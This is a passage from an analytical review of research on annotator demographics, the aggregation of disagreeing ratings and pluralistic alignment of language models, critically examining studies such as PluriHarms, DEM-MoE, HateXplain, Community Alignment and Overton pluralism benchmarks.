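Ten of the 13 traits significantly predicted harm ratings, but together they explained only about 2% of the variation (*R*² = .0232). People who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often gave higher ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. The researchers' selection procedure dropped race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion as predictors.

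Allowing traits to interact raised *R*² to .0686. For example, political differences were larger among people with more experience of online toxicity.

The researchers point out that their design limits how high these figures can go. Most of the variation in ratings lies between requests, because the requests range from harmless to plainly dangerous. Nothing about an annotator can explain why a question about child trafficking gets a higher rating than one about the weather. Suppose that differences between people's average ratings made up a tenth of all the variation. Traits could then explain at most .10, even if they predicted everyone's average perfectly, and .0232 would be almost a quarter of the maximum. (The figure of about 5% from Saakyan and colleagues doesn't have this problem, since it is a share of the differences in raters' strictness.)

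Some of the rise from .0232 to .0686 is probably overfitting. The model with interactions, which produced the higher figure, has 24 predictors and only 100 annotators. With 100 people, 24 random numbers per person would explain about a quarter of the variation in average ratings by chance. Like POPQUORN's analysis, this one has no term for the individual annotator, so its results look more certain than they are. Testing the model on a new sample of annotators would show how much of the rise is overfitting.

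A separate experiment in *PluriHarms* shows how much people differ in ways that an average can't capture. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict an individual's ratings of 50 requests. With no ratings to work from, its predictions were off by 26.3 points on average. Giving it all participants' average ratings for the other 100 requests barely helped, reducing the error to 25.4 points. Giving it the person's own ratings of those 100 requests reduced the error to 19.6, while a written value profile based on the same ratings reduced it to 23.3.

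Given a person's own ratings, the newer GPT-5 had an error of 19.5 points, no better than GPT-4.1. Neither model could closely predict a person's next answer, even with 100 earlier ones.

### A model that gains from demographic structure

Some studies have found demographics helpful. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, argue that earlier models used them poorly. Those models typically passed every annotator's information through a single network, which can fit the largest groups best.

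Their own model, DEM-MoE, is a "mixture of experts", a network with several smaller networks inside it. For each prediction, it takes in the text and learned representations of the annotator and their demographic attributes. A gate then selects the two or three small networks rated most suitable and combines their outputs. Predictions for older and younger women, for example, can share one small network but differ in another, so the model can learn patterns of judgement common to people with the same combination of attributes without treating all women alike.

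Xu and colleagues compared DEM-MoE with several other models on five datasets. On toxicity, DEM-MoE had the smallest prediction error in every demographic group they examined. It also did best for most groups on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings and on ratings of doctor-patient conversations. On politeness, it was statistically tied with the best models for gender and education. On DICES-350, a fine-tuned Llama model did better. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between demographics and safety ratings in that dataset.

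These results show that DEM-MoE predicts ratings well, but not how much of its success comes from demographics. It differs from the models it was compared with in both its architecture and the information it receives. It also receives the annotators' identities, and in four of the five datasets, 85% to 92% of annotators appeared in both the training and the test data, so the model could often rely on a person's own ratings from training. Shuffling the annotators among demographic groups, as in the 2023 experiment, would show how much the groups contribute apart from the model's design.

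The toxicity result is the most persuasive because only 40% of annotators overlapped there. It uses the full dataset that the 2023 experiment sampled, with more than 17,000 annotators and over 2,500 combinations of attributes. With so many people, a model is more likely to learn what members of a small group have in common. It also has less information about each person, so demographics can add more to its predictions.

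Other researchers have reported conflicting results too. According to Orlikowski and colleagues, Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while annotators' ID numbers made predictions worse than using the text alone. Differences in data and model design may explain the conflict, but nobody has yet shown which differences matter.

On present evidence, demographics help most in predicting a person's judgements when the question is closely tied to the demographic category, as political opinions are to party, or when a model has data on many people but little on the person in question. A person's own earlier answers are usually a better guide. Developers should therefore be wary of assuming they know an annotator's values from a demographic form, but they still need to collect this information to check whether a dataset serves one group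 worse than another.

### Asking a language model to imitate a missing group

A developer may want to simulate annotators from groups that are hard to recruit. In demographic prompting, the developer describes a person to a language model, such as a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, and asks it to answer as she would. If this worked, the developer could fill in the demographic combinations missing from an annotator pool at almost no cost.

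Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographic descriptions of annotators helped Llama 3 8B predict their ratings when the model had not been trained on those ratings. The descriptions raised the macro F1 score for politeness by about three points. On the other four tasks, they mostly made no difference or made predictions slightly worse. With the descriptions, the 70-billion-parameter version improved slightly on intimacy, politeness and sentiment but did worse on safety and offensiveness.

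Models also predicted less accurately from a plain list of attributes than from full sentences with the same facts. The wording of a description doesn't change what the person described thinks of an email, so this is a reason to doubt that the models were drawing on stable knowledge of the groups.

Both versions of Llama date from 2024, and current models may imitate groups better. But if demographics only weakly predict a person's ratings, even a model that imitated groups perfectly would often get a person's ratings wrong when given only their demographics.

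Xu and colleagues report a more optimistic result. They used demographic prompts to generate artificial ratings for groups with few annotators, and found that these ratings agreed moderately well with human ratings and could supplement the training data. The best way to combine artificial and human ratings varied between datasets.

Simulated annotators can also be too similar. As Orlikowski and colleagues note, Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that chat-tuned models prompted with a demographic profile tend to put most of their probability on a single answer. Suppose that 60% of a group accept a claim and 40% reject it. A developer who asks such a model for 50 simulated members might get 50 acceptances. This would repeat the ecological fallacy 50 times and leave the group's disagreement out of the dataset.

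Simulating annotators with a language model is also a problem for a value dataset like ValuePrism. Sorensen and colleagues recruited people because they feared that GPT-4 had left out the values of some groups. If a language model plays a member of one of those groups and reports what is missing, it relies on the kind of knowledge whose gaps they wanted to find. A developer could check the simulated answers against those of real members, but a developer with enough real members for a good check could use their answers instead.

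## What happens to minority judgements when labels are combined

Recruiting real members of a group puts their judgements into the raw data but not necessarily into the finished labels. Suppose a group makes up 13% of a pool and five randomly chosen raters judge each item. If *p* is the group's share of the pool, the chance that at least three of the five belong to it is:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

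When each item has five raters drawn at random, a group that makes up 13% of the rater pool holds the majority, and so can settle the vote by itself, on 1.8% of items. About half of the items have no rater from the group at all. A group of 20% holds the majority on 5.8% of items. Adding raters makes such majorities rarer. With 11 raters per item, the 13% group holds the majority on about 0.1% of items.

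A minority group's judgement can still become the majority label if enough other raters share it. In the DICES conversation about the lynching tree, 70% of Black raters and 36% of white raters called the conversation unsafe. If those rates held generally, a majority vote among five white raters would label it unsafe 25% of the time, and a vote among five Black raters 84% of the time. For five raters from a pool that is 13% Black and 87% white, the figure is 32%, so making the pool diverse barely changes the label. With 51 raters from that pool, the figure drops to about 8%, because only 40% of the pool would call the conversation unsafe and a larger sample reflects the pool's majority more reliably.

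### Four ways to combine the same ratings

Suppose 100 people from the mixed pool rate that conversation, and 9 of the 13 Black raters and 31 of the 87 white raters call it unsafe. The label depends on how the developer combines their answers.

| Rule | Result | What remains | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Safe" | The most common answer | The other 40 answers |
| Average | 40% unsafe | How divided the raters were | Which raters disagreed |
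| Vote with equal weight for each group | "Unsafe" (52%) | An influence for each group that doesn't depend on its size | The number of people behind each view |
| Keep every rating | 100 separate answers | Everything the raters recorded | Nothing yet |

Averaging labels preserves more information about minority judgements than taking a majority vote, but very different sets of answers can have the same average. On a five-point scale, an average of 3 could mean that all five raters chose 3, or that two chose 1, two chose 5 and one chose 3.

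Group weights can give a small group substantial influence. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) describes one such method, jury learning, in which a model predicts every annotator's answer and developers choose how much each demographic group counts. Weights that match the annotator pool to the population don't help in this way, because a group that makes up 13% of the population gets only 13% of the vote.

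Weighting the groups equally also makes the result depend on very few people. In the example, each Black rater counts almost seven times as much as each white rater, so two careless answers could reverse the label. If only five people judge each item, half of the items have no Black rater whose vote could receive extra weight.

Developers can also pick one rater's answer at random for each item. Over a whole dataset, the 13% group then supplies about 13% of the labels, far more than it could decide by majority vote. But the label on any single item depends on which rater was picked.

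If a dataset keeps every rating, developers can decide later how to combine them and use different rules for different purposes. They still need a rule whenever a model has to give a single answer.

### Hateful or merely offensive

Muhumuza and colleagues examined what majority voting removes from HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of the posts. On 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), the raters were divided only between "hateful" and "offensive". If two raters call a post hateful and the third calls it offensive, a majority vote records it as hateful, and the label no longer shows that the raters disagreed about how severe the post was.

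The researchers' statistical test doesn't establish their claim that disagreement concentrates at the boundary between "offensive" and "hateful". It shows that raters disagreed more often about posts with the majority label "offensive" (67.9%) than about those labelled "hateful" (50.5%) or "normal" (35.5%). "Offensive" is the middle category, so raters can depart from it in two directions, which could by itself produce more disagreement. Most of the disputed posts (57.4%) have at least one "normal" label, so raters were not only divided between "offensive" and "hateful".

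Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older language model. The first learned from majority labels. The second learned from the share of annotators who chose each label, such as two-thirds hateful and one-third offensive. The third made a separate prediction for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged these predictions.

| What the classifier learned from | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts labelled "offensive" | Average confidence in its errors at the boundary |
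|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% | 71.0% |
| Shares of raters | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 64.8% |
| Each annotator's labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 49.5% |

The lower accuracy on disputed posts is weak evidence that the classifiers lost minority judgements. Accuracy here appears to mean agreement with the majority label, so a classifier that predicted the outvoted rater's label would be counted as wrong. Low accuracy is also hard to avoid on these posts. If half of all possible raters would call a post hateful and half would call it offensive, the majority label among any three of them depends on chance, and no classifier could reliably predict it.

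When the first classifier was wrong about a boundary post, it was 71% confident on average. The third was much less confident in its errors. Training on majority labels can therefore make a disputed judgement look settled. Anyone who relies on the classifier's confidence to decide which posts need human review would miss some of the hardest cases.

The third classifier also shows that keeping individual ratings is not enough to preserve minority views. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging its 106 predictions may have removed the ones it had learned. Jury learning might have preserved them, but HateXplain doesn't include the demographic information that method requires.

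Without that information, the study can't support the claim in its title. The "minority" on each post is one outvoted rater, who could belong to any social group. That rater may hold different values, or may have misread the post or clicked the wrong button.

The researchers tried to rule out careless reading by comparing the words that raters highlighted as reasons for their labels. They divided the number of words both raters marked by the number that either marked. At the boundary, this overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one. Raters who disagreed had apparently focused on much the same words, which counts against careless reading. But a rater who can't decide between "hateful" and "offensive" would also highlight those words, and might choose the other label the next day.

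A better test would compare the many annotators who labelled at least 50 posts. If some were consistently more likely than others to call a post hateful, that would suggest stable personal thresholds, but it would not show whether those thresholds vary with religion, race or anything else. Muhumuza and colleagues cite more direct work by Fleisig and colleagues (2023), who found that modelling the ratings of the group a statement targets recovers information that a majority vote discards.

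### Whose ratings, and which training method?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings on five-point scales. The prompts all concerned gender. The responses came from a model without safety filters, and the researchers sometimes told it to answer as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Each response had about three raters, who disagreed about 85% of the time.

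The abstract reports that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, which makes the gaps sound larger than they are. If 50% of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of men would. If 50% of white participants found a response emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would. If 50% of liberals found it emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would.

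Ali and colleagues then used the new ratings to fine-tune, or further train, seven small open models. In most experiments they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce responses that people rated well and less likely to produce those they rated badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the results for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as yes or no. The table shows how much the scores differed when the researchers changed one choice at a time.

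| Choice | Comparison | Measure | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of raters | Women's or men's ratings | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Group of raters | Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
| Group of raters | White or Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| Handling of disagreement | All ratings or averages | Toxicity | 0.013 |
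| Handling of disagreement | All ratings or majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| Handling of disagreement | All ratings or unanimous items only | Toxicity | 0.203 |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| Training method | DPO or GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |

In every row, the first option scored better, with lower toxicity or higher emotional awareness. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has a model write several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above their average.

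For toxicity, technical choices mattered more than whose ratings were used. Switching from GRPO to DPO made about four times as much difference as switching from men's ratings to women's, and replacing majority votes with all the ratings made more than twice as much difference as the gender switch. The rating scale mattered only slightly more than gender. For emotional awareness, whose ratings were used mattered almost as much as the training method.

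The comparison probably understates the effect of which group supplied the ratings, because the models might have differed more with more ratings from each group. To compare groups fairly, Ali and colleagues used the same number of ratings from each. Only 138 participants were Black, so the models in the comparison by race learned from at most 690 ratings each, whereas the models that used everyone's ratings could draw on 5,475.

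Ali and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced toxicity by 0.242 when they kept all ratings, 0.229 when they averaged them, 0.158 when they used the majority vote and 0.146 when they used one randomly chosen rater's answer. They emphasise that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But averaging did almost as well as keeping all ratings, even though, like majority voting, it gives each response a single label.

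Majority voting may have done badly because of ties. When about three people choose from five answers and usually disagree, many votes end in ties, which the researchers broke at random. That would explain why majority voting was hardly better than picking one rater. Yes-or-no questions with an odd number of raters can't produce ties, so the 53% figure may not apply to them.

Keeping only unanimous items gave poor results because raters disagreed about 85% of the responses, so this rule discarded most of the training data. The discarded items were the contested ones, which a pluralist most wants to keep.

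The rating scales are hard to compare for a similar reason. The researchers converted the five-point ratings into other scales instead of asking different people to use different scales. They dropped the neutral answers to make the two-point version, so the models trained on it had less training data. A graded scale is still a sensible choice for value datasets. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend one for hate speech because it would let raters record how severe they find a post instead of forcing them to choose between "hateful" and "offensive".

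None of these scores measures how well a model represents a minority. A model can become less toxic by GPT-4o-mini's standard while moving further from what Black or conservative participants want. Ali and colleagues write that "inclusive approaches enhance safety outcomes", but their group comparisons don't fit that claim well. Models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness than those trained on white participants' ratings. The models trained on Black participants' ratings may have been less emotionally aware, or GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of the white participants. Asking Black and white participants to rate both sets of models would help show which explanation is right.

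### Values that none of the answers expresses

A minority judgement can disappear before anyone combines the ratings, because annotators who compare a language model's answers can't choose a value that none of the answers expresses. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One person might want comfort that draws on their faith, and another might want a secular reply. If all four answers are secular, both have to pick a secular one. They might pick the same one, and a researcher comparing their choices would then find no difference between religious and secular users. Recruiting more religious annotators or keeping every rating wouldn't fix this.

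Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and selected three answers to each that expressed different values. In most sets, the answers varied along one of the two dimensions that define the cultural quadrants in the safety datasets, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. A fourth answer was the default reply of Llama 3.3 70B. The 15,000 participants, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, each saw 20 prompts and chose the answers they preferred.

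Participants' choices varied widely within each of the five countries but followed a similar pattern across them, so sorting these participants by country would have revealed little. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, all since superseded. In English, the models' answers were almost all secular and oriented towards self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of the participants' scores.

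The 41% figure excludes choices of Llama's default answer, which participants picked 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice would have produced 25%. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of their main analysis because the default usually resembled one of the other answers, so secular and self-expression values had two options out of four. This is a reasonable way to study the range of people's values, but it means that the 41% describes only what people preferred when they rejected the default, and many of them were often happy with it. When the researchers included the default, choices shifted towards self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular values.

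The lack of variety is clearer in the sets of answers that annotators would normally see. Developers usually create a set by having a model answer the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. In a set of four, the chance that at least one answer expressed traditional values averaged 15%. For survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, it was 30%.

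To address this, Zhang and colleagues have the model write all four answers together, instructing it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the figures to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the instruction didn't mention either set of values.

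To see whether this variety helps a model learn, they took prompts from PRISM and created three versions of the dataset with different sets of answers. GPT-4o, acting as an annotator with a fixed outlook, picked the answer closest to a target value. They fine-tuned Llama models on those choices, and GPT-4o judged whether the new models' answers expressed the value more strongly than the original models' answers did. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B trained with DPO beat the original in this comparison. A score of 50% means no change.

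| Target value | Four independent answers from one model | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | Four contrasting answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Using 21 models instead of one made little difference, because the models all wrote similar answers. Contrasting answers from a single model worked much better, giving the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of target value, training method and model size tested.

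This experiment shows that even an annotator who always favours traditional answers can teach a model very little if the answers to choose from are almost equally traditional. It doesn't show that real annotators' preferences would be equally easy to learn, because no people took part and the same GPT-4o judge picked the preferred answers and scored the finished models.

Zhang and colleagues used contrasting answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how people disagree, although ten is few for studying a small group. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, so researchers can also study why people disagree.

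The remedy also relies on a language model to select which values to include, as ValuePrism relied on GPT-4. Even with the new instruction, 40% of the sets had no traditional answer.

In an earlier pilot for the same project, with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by inviting participants who didn't like any of the answers to describe a better one. Preference datasets could include the same option, much as the ValuePrism survey let people type in missing perspectives. Developers could then show the new answers to other annotators to find out how many people had wanted them.

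### When one model has to serve everyone

One could argue that developers can't avoid combining judgements. A single chatbot that serves everyone has to either answer a borderline request or refuse it, so when annotators disagree, its response will go against some of their judgements.

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu and colleagues accept that some settings require a single decision but argue that annotators' disagreement can remain on record. They compare this to a court that issues one binding ruling by majority vote and also publishes the dissenting opinions, which later courts can use.

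Developers who need a single decision can still keep all the ratings in the dataset and combine them only when a particular product requires it. A children's app might refuse a request if 20% of raters find it harmful, while a research tool might refuse only if 60% do. Neither developer could apply such a rule to a dataset that contained only majority labels.

Many questions don't require a single verdict. If a user asks whether to lie to protect a friend's feelings, a chatbot can explain the case for honesty and the case for kindness. The argument that aggregation is unavoidable is strongest for decisions such as whether to refuse, and much weaker for advice.

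The comparison with a court is less reassuring in other ways. Judges hear the whole case and explain their dissent, whereas most raters leave only a number. Later judges can be persuaded by a dissenting opinion, but a stored rating changes nothing unless a developer uses it. With five raters per item, half of the items would have no rater from the 13% group. A judge who dissents in one case may also be in the majority in the next, but a small group that consistently disagrees with everyone else about insults aimed at it could be outvoted on nearly every such item.

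Developers can choose rules that limit these losses. Suppose one version of a chatbot satisfies 80% of the larger group and 30% of the 13% group, while another satisfies 65% and 60%. The first satisfies more people overall, 73.5% compared with about 64%. A developer who wanted to maximize satisfaction in the worst-served group would choose the second. Xu and colleagues cite a training method, MaxMin-RLHF, that follows this principle.

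In the example, this rule also makes the chatbot worse for 15% of the larger group (about 13% of all users) to make it better for 30% of the smaller group (about 4% of all users). Whether that is fair depends on what is at stake and who ought to have a say, and no formula for combining ratings can settle it. The trade is easy to defend if the smaller group faces threats and the larger one only some unnecessary refusals, but harder if the smaller group simply dislikes the chatbot's tone.

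Developers can report how much each group loses under whichever rule they choose. Xu and colleagues suggest a measure called minority regret, which measures the gap between how well a model serves a minority and how well a model designed for that minority would. If the best possible chatbot for the smaller group satisfied 75% of its members, the first version in the example would have a regret of 45 percentage points and the second 15. Calculating regret requires ratings from enough members of the group, so developers who keep only the combined labels can't calculate it.

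## What demographic diversity can and cannot stand for

To calculate how much a minority loses from a dataset, a developer needs members of that minority in the annotator pool. There are three other reasons to include them: people from different backgrounds may know things that others miss, people affected by a system should have a say in it, and a varied pool can make errors and bias easier to detect. Of these three, only the first depends on groups giving different answers, so there is still a case for inclusion when a study finds no difference, as one did for ValuePrism.

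*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose a value dataset includes this situation and lists cleaner air and safer walking as considerations in favor, and lost trade for shops as one against.

### What members of a group may know

A woman who uses a wheelchair may notice at once that the list ignores people who can't get to the shops from the nearest car park. Other annotators would probably accept the point if she raised it, but few would think of it themselves.

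Standpoint theory offers an explanation. According to Fazelpour and Fleisher, its defenders agree that people have to achieve a standpoint, and that what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation. They also agree that people with a marginalised group's standpoint often know more about certain subjects than people without it. For example, a Black woman with the relevant standpoint may recognise that the seemingly flattering phrase "strong Black woman" can be a harmful stereotype.

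A standpoint has to be achieved, which affects whom a developer should recruit. A man who started using a wheelchair last month knows what a high kerb is like. But a campaigner who has discussed blocked routes with other disabled people for ten years will probably see more gaps in the list, and so might a non-disabled colleague who has worked with her throughout. If a developer recruits ten wheelchair users through a platform that records only whether people have a disability, all ten might be like the man.

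The size of this advantage in annotation is unclear. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue from research in philosophy, psychology and organisational science, and run no experiment of their own. Researchers could test it directly by giving the same list to disability campaigners, other disabled people and non-disabled people, then comparing what each group adds. Someone who doubts standpoint theory can still accept a weaker version of the argument, which assumes only that people in different situations have different evidence.

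The philosophers Fazelpour and Fleisher expect varied backgrounds to help most when a task is complex, uncertain, or requires knowledge of a particular situation. Varied backgrounds may make little difference in routine work. They also argue that disagreement can be informative even in tasks that aren't subjective, contrary to a common assumption. For example, experts who label clinical data can disagree in ways that matter, even though whether a patient has a disease is a matter of fact.

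If groups gave the same answers on every item and named the same missing considerations, the argument from knowledge would be much weaker for that dataset. The ValuePrism survey doesn't show that groups agreed this closely, because Sorensen and colleagues compared average rates and didn't analyse what each group said was missing.

### Why affected people have a claim to a say

Suppose wheelchair users gave the same answers about street closures as everyone else. They would still have a claim to be asked, because the closures affect them, just as someone who always votes with the majority still has a right to vote.

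Political theorists use the term descriptive representation for cases where representatives share traits or experiences with the people they represent. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin distinguishes standing for people in this way from acting for them. She objects that we can hold representatives to account for what they do but not for what they are. The objection is stronger for annotators, since no group chose them or can remove them.

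Jane Mansbridge gives a qualified defence of descriptive representation in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999). She thinks it can be worth its costs in four circumstances:

- mistrust hampers communication between a group and outsiders;
- the group's interests on an issue have not yet taken clear shape;
- society has long treated the group as unfit to rule;
- past discrimination has made the political system less legitimate in the group's eyes.

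Unformed interests are probably common on questions about AI. Few disability organisations have a settled position on how a chatbot should weigh access against clean air, so someone with relevant experience may judge a new case better than someone who only knows the group's published demands. Mistrust matters if people would speak more openly to an interviewer from their own community, but an online form has no interviewer. The argument about fitness to rule hardly applies, because the public never sees anonymous annotators exercising power.

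An annotator pool that gives people a fair say may not be the best one for gathering useful knowledge. Xu and colleagues recommend a pool that reflects the diversity of the target population, which is a reasonable way to share influence. But a developer looking for missing considerations should recruit extra people from small groups.

### How a varied pool exposes errors

To find out whether a dataset suits wheelchair users worse than other people, a developer has to recruit enough wheelchair users to compare. Sorensen and colleagues could test for group differences only because they had recruited from many groups, so their result would be an odd reason to stop recruiting that way. The next dataset may contain different problems. If many large studies of similar items found close agreement between groups, a developer could reasonably spend less on this check.

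Diverse groups can also catch errors through discussion. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research showing that people in socially homogeneous groups tend to assume that others share their knowledge and views, so they pass on less information and may keep objections to themselves. Members of mixed groups expect to disagree, so they prepare better and explain more, which can help even if they turn out to agree. These benefits require annotators to talk to one another, or at least to expect to. ValuePrism's annotators each answered a survey, so their diversity couldn't help in this way.

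Disagreement among annotators is also evidence about how far to trust a label. If annotators disagreed widely about certain posts, developers should be less confident in how a model trained on their labels will treat similar posts. Fazelpour and Fleisher call the unjustified suppression of disagreement during development "perspectival homogenization" and include the loss of this evidence among its harms.

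### Objections to recruiting by group

Recruiting annotators by group can encourage stereotypes. A developer who asks a wheelchair user for "the disabled view" commits the ecological fallacy of inferring a person's views from her group. The wheelchair user may love car-free streets because traffic frightens her, even if other wheelchair users don't. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic categories to define and audit a population, without assuming that its members share a viewpoint. The developer can then use the category to decide whom to ask, and ask each person for their own view.

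Another objection is that a few recruits can't speak for a group. Members of the same group often disagree, as Ali and colleagues found when people rated the toxicity of chatbot answers. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44 among Black raters, 0.35 among white raters, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. If 60% of wheelchair users want more car-free streets and a developer picks three at random, there is a 35% chance that most of them will be against the idea. With 25 recruits, the chance falls to about 15%.

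The objection is right about measuring a group's opinion. But a recruit can raise a consideration without speaking for anyone else, and only one person needs to mention parking for disabled drivers to put it on the list. If 10% of wheelchair users would mention it, recruiting 29 of them gives a 95% chance that at least one will.

Items may also be broadly accepted because they are bland, like the one about cleaner air. That is a good reason not to treat acceptance as evidence of pluralism, but it doesn't count against recruiting diverse annotators, who can also judge contested items and say what is missing.

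Some disagreement comes from error or prejudice. An annotator might reject an item about access for disabled people because he misread it, or because he thinks they should stay at home. Fazelpour and Fleisher agree that not every minority position deserves preserving. They suggest asking annotators for their reasons, so that a developer can give less weight to a judgement based on a fallacy. Drawing on work by Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, they favor a balanced presentation when competing views are equally justified. When there is a justified consensus, they favor presenting views in proportion to their support, so that outliers don't get undue attention.

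Someone still has to decide which reasons are good, and the majority may judge badly. Fazelpour and Fleisher imagine an evaluator who spots a privacy risk that her colleagues miss, because she knows which other datasets an attacker could combine with a model's output. If nobody hears her explanation, she looks like a careless outlier. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) identifies three datasets whose makers excluded such annotators for being inconsistent with the others. Keeping the judgement and its reason on record is safer, even if the judgement doesn't count equally towards the label. For items about disability, disabled people should help decide which reasons count.

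### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

The right annotator pool also depends on what the developer wants a model to do with different views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* distinguishes three kinds of pluralism in models. The table applies them to Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical city, where 50% of people want many more car-free streets, 30% want more with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

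| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What developers need from a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all three positions in one answer | A complete list of reasonable views |
| Steerable | Follows a requested perspective, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first | Views linked to the values or groups behind them |
| Distributional | Gives each position in 50%, 30% and 20% of its answers | The share of a defined population that holds each view |

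*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* uses "Overton window", a political term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable, to mean the set of reasonable answers to a question. It counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The second criterion could exclude a religious duty that only 1% of people recognise, however important it is to them. If the bar is very low, the model may present a weak view as the equal of a strong one. The paper suggests stating how much support each answer has.

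Demographic diversity among annotators helps developers find reasonable views, but a list of those views can be complete regardless of who wrote it. Steerable pluralism also requires developers to know which values or groups go with which views, and in associating views with a group, they risk reducing it to a stereotype.

Distributional pluralism depends most on who takes part, because an unrepresentative pool gives the wrong proportions. Evidence that groups agree on every item would be useful, since one set of proportions would then suit them all. If groups differ, matching the overall average isn't enough. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose the same option. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall rate of 50%, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

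Researchers need a different measure for each kind of pluralism. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions, scores Overton pluralism by the percentage of listed values that an answer covers. It scores steerable pluralism by how often answers keep to the requested perspective, and distributional pluralism by the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the expected one.

### Measuring coverage with people's own views

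A coverage score depends on where the list of views comes from. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that VITAL checks answers against values from ValuePrism. GPT-4 generated those values, so a model loses no points on VITAL for omitting a value that GPT-4 also omitted.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked people for their own views instead. They recruited 1,208 Americans on Prolific to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The study had 60 questions, on subjects such as climate policy, religion and family, and each participant was given three. For each question, participants did three things:

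1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read answers from eight language models and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each represented their perspective.
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions, and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the people who held it gave the model's answer an average rating of at least 4. The score for one question is:

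Coverage = number of viewpoints covered / number of viewpoints found

A model's overall score is its average coverage across the questions. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints, so an answer that covered only stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters and would score the same answer at about 0.66.

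Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42. If a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight models covered it, the score would still be only 0.69. Newer models have replaced all eight, so these scores may not describe current ones. Still, the pooled result suggests that asking several models instead of one may still leave gaps in a value dataset.

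On the weighted score, a hypothetical model that covered only the most common viewpoint on each question would get 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 did better, with 0.530. Models may find it harder to reach the cutoff with larger groups because small groups sometimes reach it by luck. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest instead that ratings from larger groups may be noisier, but this is less likely because an average of many ratings is steadier than an average of a few. About 60 people answered each question, and the averages in the paper imply that roughly 32 of them held the most common viewpoint and about four held each of the others. Suppose a model's true average rating is 3.6 in every group, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. Four people would give it an average of at least 4 about 30% of the time, and 32 people would do so about 3% of the time. The scores are therefore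 least reliable for minority viewpoints.

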